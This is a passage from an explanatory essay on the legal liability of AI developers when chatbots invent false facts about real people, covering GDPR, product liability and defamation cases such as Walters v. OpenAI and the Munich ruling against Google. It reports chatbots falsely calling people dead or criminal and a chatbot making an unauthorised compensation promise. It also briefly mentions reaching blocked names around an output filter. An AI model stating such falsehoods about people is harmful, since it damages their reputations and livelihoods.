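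Hacker's version deals with this better because it depends on the particular error. Trivial mistakes would not breach the accuracy principle. Some errors, like the accusation against Holmen, are so grave that they would breach it in any setting. Others become serious because of how they are used, as when an AI agent puts a wrong birth date on an identity card application. A false claim that someone has died may do little harm in a casual chat, but it is about the worst error possible in a bank's identity check. Hacker would divide responsibility according to who influenced the processing, so the bank might share it with the developer.

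### What blocking a name does

Developers have often dealt with these errors by suppressing the person's name. In August 2024 Microsoft's chatbot Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a confessed child abuser, an escaped psychiatric patient and a con man who preyed on widows. These descriptions applied to defendants in trials he had covered. Copilot also gave out his address and telephone number.

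heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, which failed because no real person counted as the author. Bavaria's data protection office then contacted Microsoft. The accusations disappeared, and a few days later they were back. Microsoft's remedy, according to Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, was an output filter that stopped Copilot from using Bernklau's name at all.

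An output filter checks what the model has written before the user sees it. The model is still as likely to connect Bernklau with the crimes, so the error can return if someone removes the filter or reaches the model by another route, as Willison did with OpenAI's blocked names. The filter also hides everything true about the person. Magnussen and Böhme point out that readers and potential employers may no longer find a blocked journalist's work. In Hanff's recruiter example, software that gets an error message instead of a profile might discard the application anyway.

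Web search only sometimes solves the problem. It seems to have ended the false murder story about Holmen, since a search would find no such murder. But Copilot confused Bernklau, a reporter, with the people he wrote about. His articles were accurate, so giving Copilot the same articles again would not necessarily help.

The European Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR, part of its Digital Omnibus, would let developers filter sensitive data, such as health information, out of a model's outputs when removing the memorised data from the model itself would take disproportionate effort. Hacker objects that the Commission put this option in a recital, part of the law's non-binding preamble, even though it seems to displace people's rights to erasure and correction.

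OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* sets out the company's current procedure, which lets anyone, with or without an account, ask OpenAI to keep inaccurate information about them out of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest, does not investigate disputed facts itself, and may refuse. Hanff could probably meet the requirements, since the identity document OpenAI asks for would be decent evidence that he is alive. But the procedure does not offer to correct information, only to remove it, and it requests links to the chats in which the information appeared. A rejected jobseeker has no link to the recruiter's chat and may not know that it exists.

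### Which losses count as product damage?

Under product liability, the applicant would not have to prove fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* quotes the Dublin lawyer Barry Scannell, who explains that a claimant need only show that the product was defective and caused harm.

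The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, so they do not cover the version of ChatGPT that Hanff used. They would also do little for Hanff's applicant in a claim over a later model, because they compensate only for listed harms. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives these as death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data.

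A refused loan is not among the harms the directive covers. According to its preamble, "pure economic loss" (financial loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to property), privacy infringements and discrimination should not trigger liability by themselves. Damage to reputation is not listed as a harm either. Lost income counts only if it results from a listed harm. For instance, someone might recover it if a false murder accusation caused a medically certified depression that left them unable to work, but ordinary distress would not be enough. A false claim that someone has died also does not corrupt data in the directive's sense, which concerns things like files deleted from a person's hard drive.

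A claim may fail at an earlier stage, because the preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the CJEU rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who suffered a skin reaction after following a printed health tip that gave the wrong treatment time. The newspaper was a product, but the bad advice did not make it defective. OpenAI could argue that a false biography is likewise only information. A claimant could reply that a newspaper prints words somebody else wrote, while ChatGPT's whole function is to produce the words, so a false answer means the software is working badly. That reply seems right to the extent that the directive covers harm from running software, but the text does not settle the question.

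The directive leaves other routes open, including compensation under the GDPR and claims under national law. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich applied national law to prohibit false allegations of fraud against a business (LG München I, 2026).

### The withdrawn directive and a model from drug law

The Commission had planned a second law for claims that depend on fault. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. It would also have made causation easier to prove. If a claimant showed that a developer had breached a relevant duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the output.

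The proposal would have helped a refused borrower show that careless training led to a false report of their death. The borrower would still have had to prove that the training was careless and that the report led to the refusal. Which losses counted would have depended on national law, so the proposal might have covered financial loss in countries that already compensate for it.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. Another guest, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, names Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak among the members who see gaps in the law. Their immediate concern is reported incidents in which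 AI agents affected outside organisations during testing. A law written for those incidents could easily fail to cover false statements about people, such as a chatbot's claim that a living man is dead.

Hacker's proposal specifically addresses hallucinations. It borrows from section 84 of Germany's Pharmaceutical Act, which makes a drug company strictly liable when a medicine, used as intended, does more harm than medical science considers acceptable. The company may sell a useful but risky product, and in return it compensates people for such harm without proof of fault. Applied to AI, developers or deployers would be strictly liable if hallucinations exceeded scientifically acceptable levels and caused serious harm. Regulators could also order a model's deletion as a last resort, which is the closest proposal in this literature to Hanff's demand that ChatGPT be destroyed.

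The plan depends on who sets the acceptable error rate and what happens below it. Hacker justifies strict liability as something developers owe in return for being allowed to impose a risk that society has accepted, which suggests that they should compensate people for the residual errors too. But Hacker's proposed rule applies only once the error rate exceeds the accepted limit. If a model wrongly reports one applicant in 1,000 as dead and experts consider that rate tolerable, the applicant gets nothing under the new rule. The applicant might even be worse off, because Hacker would apply the same limit to the GDPR's existing rights to correction, erasure and compensation in cases of hallucination.

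## Can a person sue a developer for defamation when its model invents facts?

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's accuracy principle, so Americans have mostly turned to defamation law when a chatbot invents something about them. A claimant generally has to prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to at least one other person, was at fault in doing so, and harmed their reputation. No American court is publicly known to have awarded defamation damages against an AI developer.

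### Would a false death count?

Hanff could easily prove that the statement was false, and ChatGPT presented it as plain fact.

Publication is harder to prove, because ChatGPT gave its first answer to Hanff himself, and a false statement that reaches only its subject is not defamation. Other users later received similar answers, which gives him an argument, although OpenAI could reply that those users had read his account and knew he was alive. The recruiter Hanff imagines would make a better witness, but only if a person read the answer. If software discards the application automatically, perhaps nobody has received the statement. In *Fernandez v. RentGrow* (2024), a US appeals court ruled against a man whose tenant-screening report wrongly linked him to a name on a sanctions list, because he had no evidence that the property manager had read and understood that entry.

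The claim would probably fail for lack of harm to reputation. In *Cohen v. New York Times* (1912), a New York appeals court held that a newspaper's false notice of a living man's death was not libellous in itself, because dying is no disgrace. England's Defamation Act 2013 sets a different test with much the same result. Under the Act, a statement is not defamatory unless it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A false report of someone's death can lead a lender to refuse them a mortgage without making anyone think worse of them. Holmen would not have this problem, because ChatGPT called him a murderer.

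*Ratcliffe v Evans* (1892), an older English case, is closer to Hanff's facts. A newspaper had wrongly reported that an engineer's firm no longer existed, and the Court of Appeal let the engineer recover damages for lost business even though the report was not defamatory. But this kind of claim, now called malicious falsehood, requires malice, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI acted with malice toward Hanff.

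The bank example could still support a defamation claim, because a statement that is harmless to most readers can defame someone in the eyes of a reader who knows an extra fact. A loan officer who is handling Hanff's application and reads that he is dead may well suspect fraud. An American claimant would also have to show that the developer was at fault, which for a private person usually means negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the developer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

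### Walters v. OpenAI

The fullest American ruling so far came from a Georgia state court on May 19, 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the gun news site AmmoLand, had been researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. The law firm Loeb & Loeb describes the exchange in its case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then supplied a link to the document, and ChatGPT responded that it could not open it. After he made more attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary stating that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, whom it identified as the foundation's treasurer, of embezzlement. Walters was a radio host who had nothing to do with the case.

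Riehl was especially unlikely to believe the accusation because he sat on the foundation's board, had a copy of the real complaint, and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. He confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false, and nobody else received it.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on three independent grounds, one of which was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts, and Cason applied this test to a reader in Riehl's position. ChatGPT's output had included warnings to Riehl that it could not read the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. OpenAI's terms of use also included a warning about errors, and Riehl had not believed the answer.

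Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued that releasing a product known to hallucinate was negligent in itself, but Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability. Because Walters was a prominent broadcaster, he also had to show actual malice, not just negligence.

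Finally, Walters admitted under questioning that the output had done him no harm. Georgia law can presume damage when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but the admission rebutted that presumption. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

OpenAI's disclaimers made it less reasonable to read the output as fact, and they were evidence that OpenAI had taken care, which counted against a finding of fault. But OpenAI had other evidence on both points, and Walters would have lost for lack of damage even if the company had never published a warning. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman remarks that if such disclaimers are enough, this whole type of lawsuit is moot. Goldman also doubts the use of industry practice as a yardstick, because OpenAI is large enough to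 set the standard by which courts would judge it.

A better-prepared claimant could now bring the evidence that Walters lacked. OpenAI's own test results suggest that training a model to decline more often works. The claimant would still have to show that OpenAI could have done this when it released the model.

### What happens when readers believe the answer

The finding on meaning depends on readers who know not to take a chatbot's answers as fact, and there may be fewer of them as chatbots improve. Nataly Tedone, a reputation lawyer, made this argument on the media law blog Inforrm a year after the ruling. As people come to use AI in professional decisions, Tedone expects them to treat its answers as authoritative and stop checking them, despite any disclaimer. Courts would then find it harder to hold that a reasonable user could not have taken an answer as fact.

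Regular users also see more mistakes, as Riehl had, so familiarity does not always produce trust. But Hanff's recruiter, almost Riehl's opposite, knows nothing about the 11,000 applicants, has no original document to compare with the answer, and is using the model to avoid checking each applicant. A court that asked what a reasonable reader in the recruiter's position would believe might well reach a different result from Cason's.

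In *Defamation in the AI Age*, Lambert (2025) asks what would happen if many people received an output, if they believed it, if the claimant had notified the developer, or if the claimant could prove financial loss. Later lawsuits raise all of these questions, but American courts have answered few of them.

According to PPC Land, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general, but there had been no such lawsuit. Wolf River sued Google in state court in March 2025, alleging that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results, cited sources that did not contain the claim. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract, and the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million.

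The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) rates Wolf River's case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of economic loss. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts. No ruling on the merits has surfaced.

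Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two developers in Delaware. He sued Meta in April 2025 over a chatbot's false statement that he took part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and they settled four months later without a ruling on his legal claim. In October 2025 he sued Google over 22 statements, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record.

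On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the second case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Google relied on *Walters* and on its disclaimers. Adams answered that the Georgia court ruled in *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence, while nobody had yet established which disclaimers Google's users had seen. Delaware law also does not require a claimant to show that anyone believed the statement.

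The decision establishes only that Starbuck could possibly succeed, which is all a Delaware judge considers at this stage. His evidence of a mass audience is output from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. His evidence of malice includes output stating that Google had engineered the AI to be biased against people like him. Adams accepted both for now, but a model that invents criminal records can just as easily invent a user count, so these "admissions" are very weak evidence unless Google's own records support them.

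Starbuck's letters are better evidence. A claimant who must prove actual malice has to show it in the people responsible for the publication, and when a model invents a statement, none of them may have had that state of mind before somebody complained. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. If the letters described the same accusations and reached people who could have stopped them, he has a serious argument. Hanff's applicant could not send such a letter, because the applicant does not suspect that anything false has been said.

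Notice is also central to *Keene v. Google*, a case in federal court in Illinois. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became a television series, alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026 and treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact. In his amended complaint of October 14, Keene says that Google apologised privately in 2025 and that false statements continued until late September 2026. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

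In an earlier case, Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 after Bing confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so his claim never got a public hearing on the merits.

### Munich and Hangzhou

LG München I, a regional court in Munich, has gone further than any of these American courts. On May 28, 2026, it held Google directly responsible for AI Overviews about two related publishing companies. Someone had searched for the parent company's name with the German word for a fraud scheme, which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and ties to dubious firms. None of the pages it cited connected the publishers with those firms.

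Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. LG München I held that the overview was Google's own statement, because Google's AI had combined the sources into new claims and only Google could influence how that AI worked. Google therefore could not use the protections that European law gives to hosts of other people's content. The judges also noted that the publishers could not sue the cited websites, which had never made the claims, so they might have had no effective remedy if Google were not responsible either.

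Google's lawyers also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it by further research, and added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check them. This is a good answer to Google's argument in the American cases that people should not rely on a product meant to save them reading. But the court also noted that the overview's text gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning within the answer might still matter in another case.

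The ruling is limited to a preliminary injunction, which forbids Google from repeating the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and awards no damages. German law does not require fault for this kind of injunction, so the court did not have to decide whether Google had been careless. PPC Land notes that a Frankfurt court rejected a similar application in September 2025 because the overview, read in full, was not false. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google announced an appeal in June. No decision on the appeal has surfaced. A Google spokesperson told Deutsche Welle that the "vast majority" of overviews were accurate (Connor).

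The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a dispute that did not involve reputation. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai's October 2026 article for the IAPP, describes a student to whom a chatbot gave false information about a university campus. When the student corrected it, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the provider, because an AI is not a legal person, and that a chatbot is a service subject to fault-based liability. The provider had warned users and built in safeguards against hallucination, and the student had shown no actual harm.

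According to the article's summary, courts increasingly hold providers responsible for managing these risks. Courts do now examine how providers manage them, but OpenAI in Georgia and the Chinese provider both won their cases, and their precautions counted in their favour.

### Negligence or strict liability?

People other than Hanff make the case for requiring developers to pay. Developers profit from the product, and only they can retrain the model. They can also spread the cost. A company with 50 million subscribers could cover $50 million a year in compensation by charging each of them an extra dollar a year, whereas an applicant who loses a mortgage bears the whole loss.

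These arguments do not show whether negligence or strict liability is the better rule. A common test of negligence, from the American judge Learned Hand, asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a model's false statements cause 1,000 losses a year, averaging $2,000 each. Training it to abstain more often would cost $500,000 and prevent half of them, saving $1 million, so a developer that does not do this is negligent. Preventing the other half would cost $3 million and save another $1 million, so a developer that leaves those errors is not negligent. The 500 people whom the model still harms would get nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability the developer would pay them a total of $1 million.

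In this example the developer takes the same precautions under either rule, because spending $3 million to avoid paying $1 million would lose money. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that strict liability, unlike negligence, also gives a company a reason to do less of the risky activity. A developer might stop its model from answering any questions about private individuals. A weakness of negligence, as Walters showed, is that the claimant has to identify the missing precaution while the developer holds most of the evidence.

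Developers' defenders point out that nobody can remove every error. Cason worried that under strict liability a company could not operate a model like ChatGPT without facing liability for its mistakes. That is true, but a company can face such liability and stay in business, as English newspapers have long done under a defamation law that generally does not require proof of fault. The United States has less freedom to choose such a rule because the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose defamation liability on publishers and broadcasters without fault.

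Users also shape outputs. Google accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to produce the statements (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, Reuters). If a claimant has coaxed a model into an accusation that nobody else would see, the developer should not have to pay damages. Hanff's opening question was neutral and did not coax the model in this way.

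Over-blocking is a more serious objection. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) predicts that answer engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses they might confuse with others. Microsoft's block on Bernklau's name shows that developers do sometimes suppress names. The Munich case offers some evidence against the objection. After the publishers complained, Google's overview changed, and the new text warned readers not to confuse the company with a dubious firm. Google says the change came from machine learning, so it may not have been a deliberate correction, but the new text gave readers accurate information without hiding the name.

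Techdirt has warned that liability would push companies to monitor people's chats, and a rule requiring developers to prevent every false statement would create that pressure. A duty to act once someone complains would create much less, but it would not help an applicant who never learns of the error. Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, objects that broad liability would slow innovation. The cost could fall hardest on small companies, which Goldman thinks may struggle to afford the precautions that OpenAI can. No country has yet applied strict liability to chatbots' false statements for long enough to measure the effect.

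### Two American bills

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it could cover a refused loan, which the EU's product liability directive does not. A design claim would generally require a reasonable alternative design, which makes it closer to a negligence claim than the term "product liability" implies. A model trained to abstain more often could meet that requirement. The bill would also limit developers' use of contract terms to escape liability. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

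The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and a rejected applicant is a third party. It is less clear whether a false sentence in a recruiter's chat window counts as an "action", because the term fits an AI agent that breaks into a computer system much better than a chatbot that gets a biography wrong. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

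<!-- Note for the editor: the pages supplied did not include several things the brief asked to have checked. The following come from general knowledge and need checking: Cohen v. New York Times; the wording of section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013; Fernandez v. RentGrow; Ratcliffe v Evans; Gertz; the Hand test and Shavell; the positions of Techdirt (on monitoring chats) and Dean Ball, which rest on your brief; and the AI LEAD Act's text and current status, above all its definition of harm and its design-defect test. The SAFE AI Act passage rests on the background summary of Transformer's article, not on the draft itself. Only one of the two Chinese cases in the IAPP article was readable, and the date of the Hangzhou ruling is missing. -->
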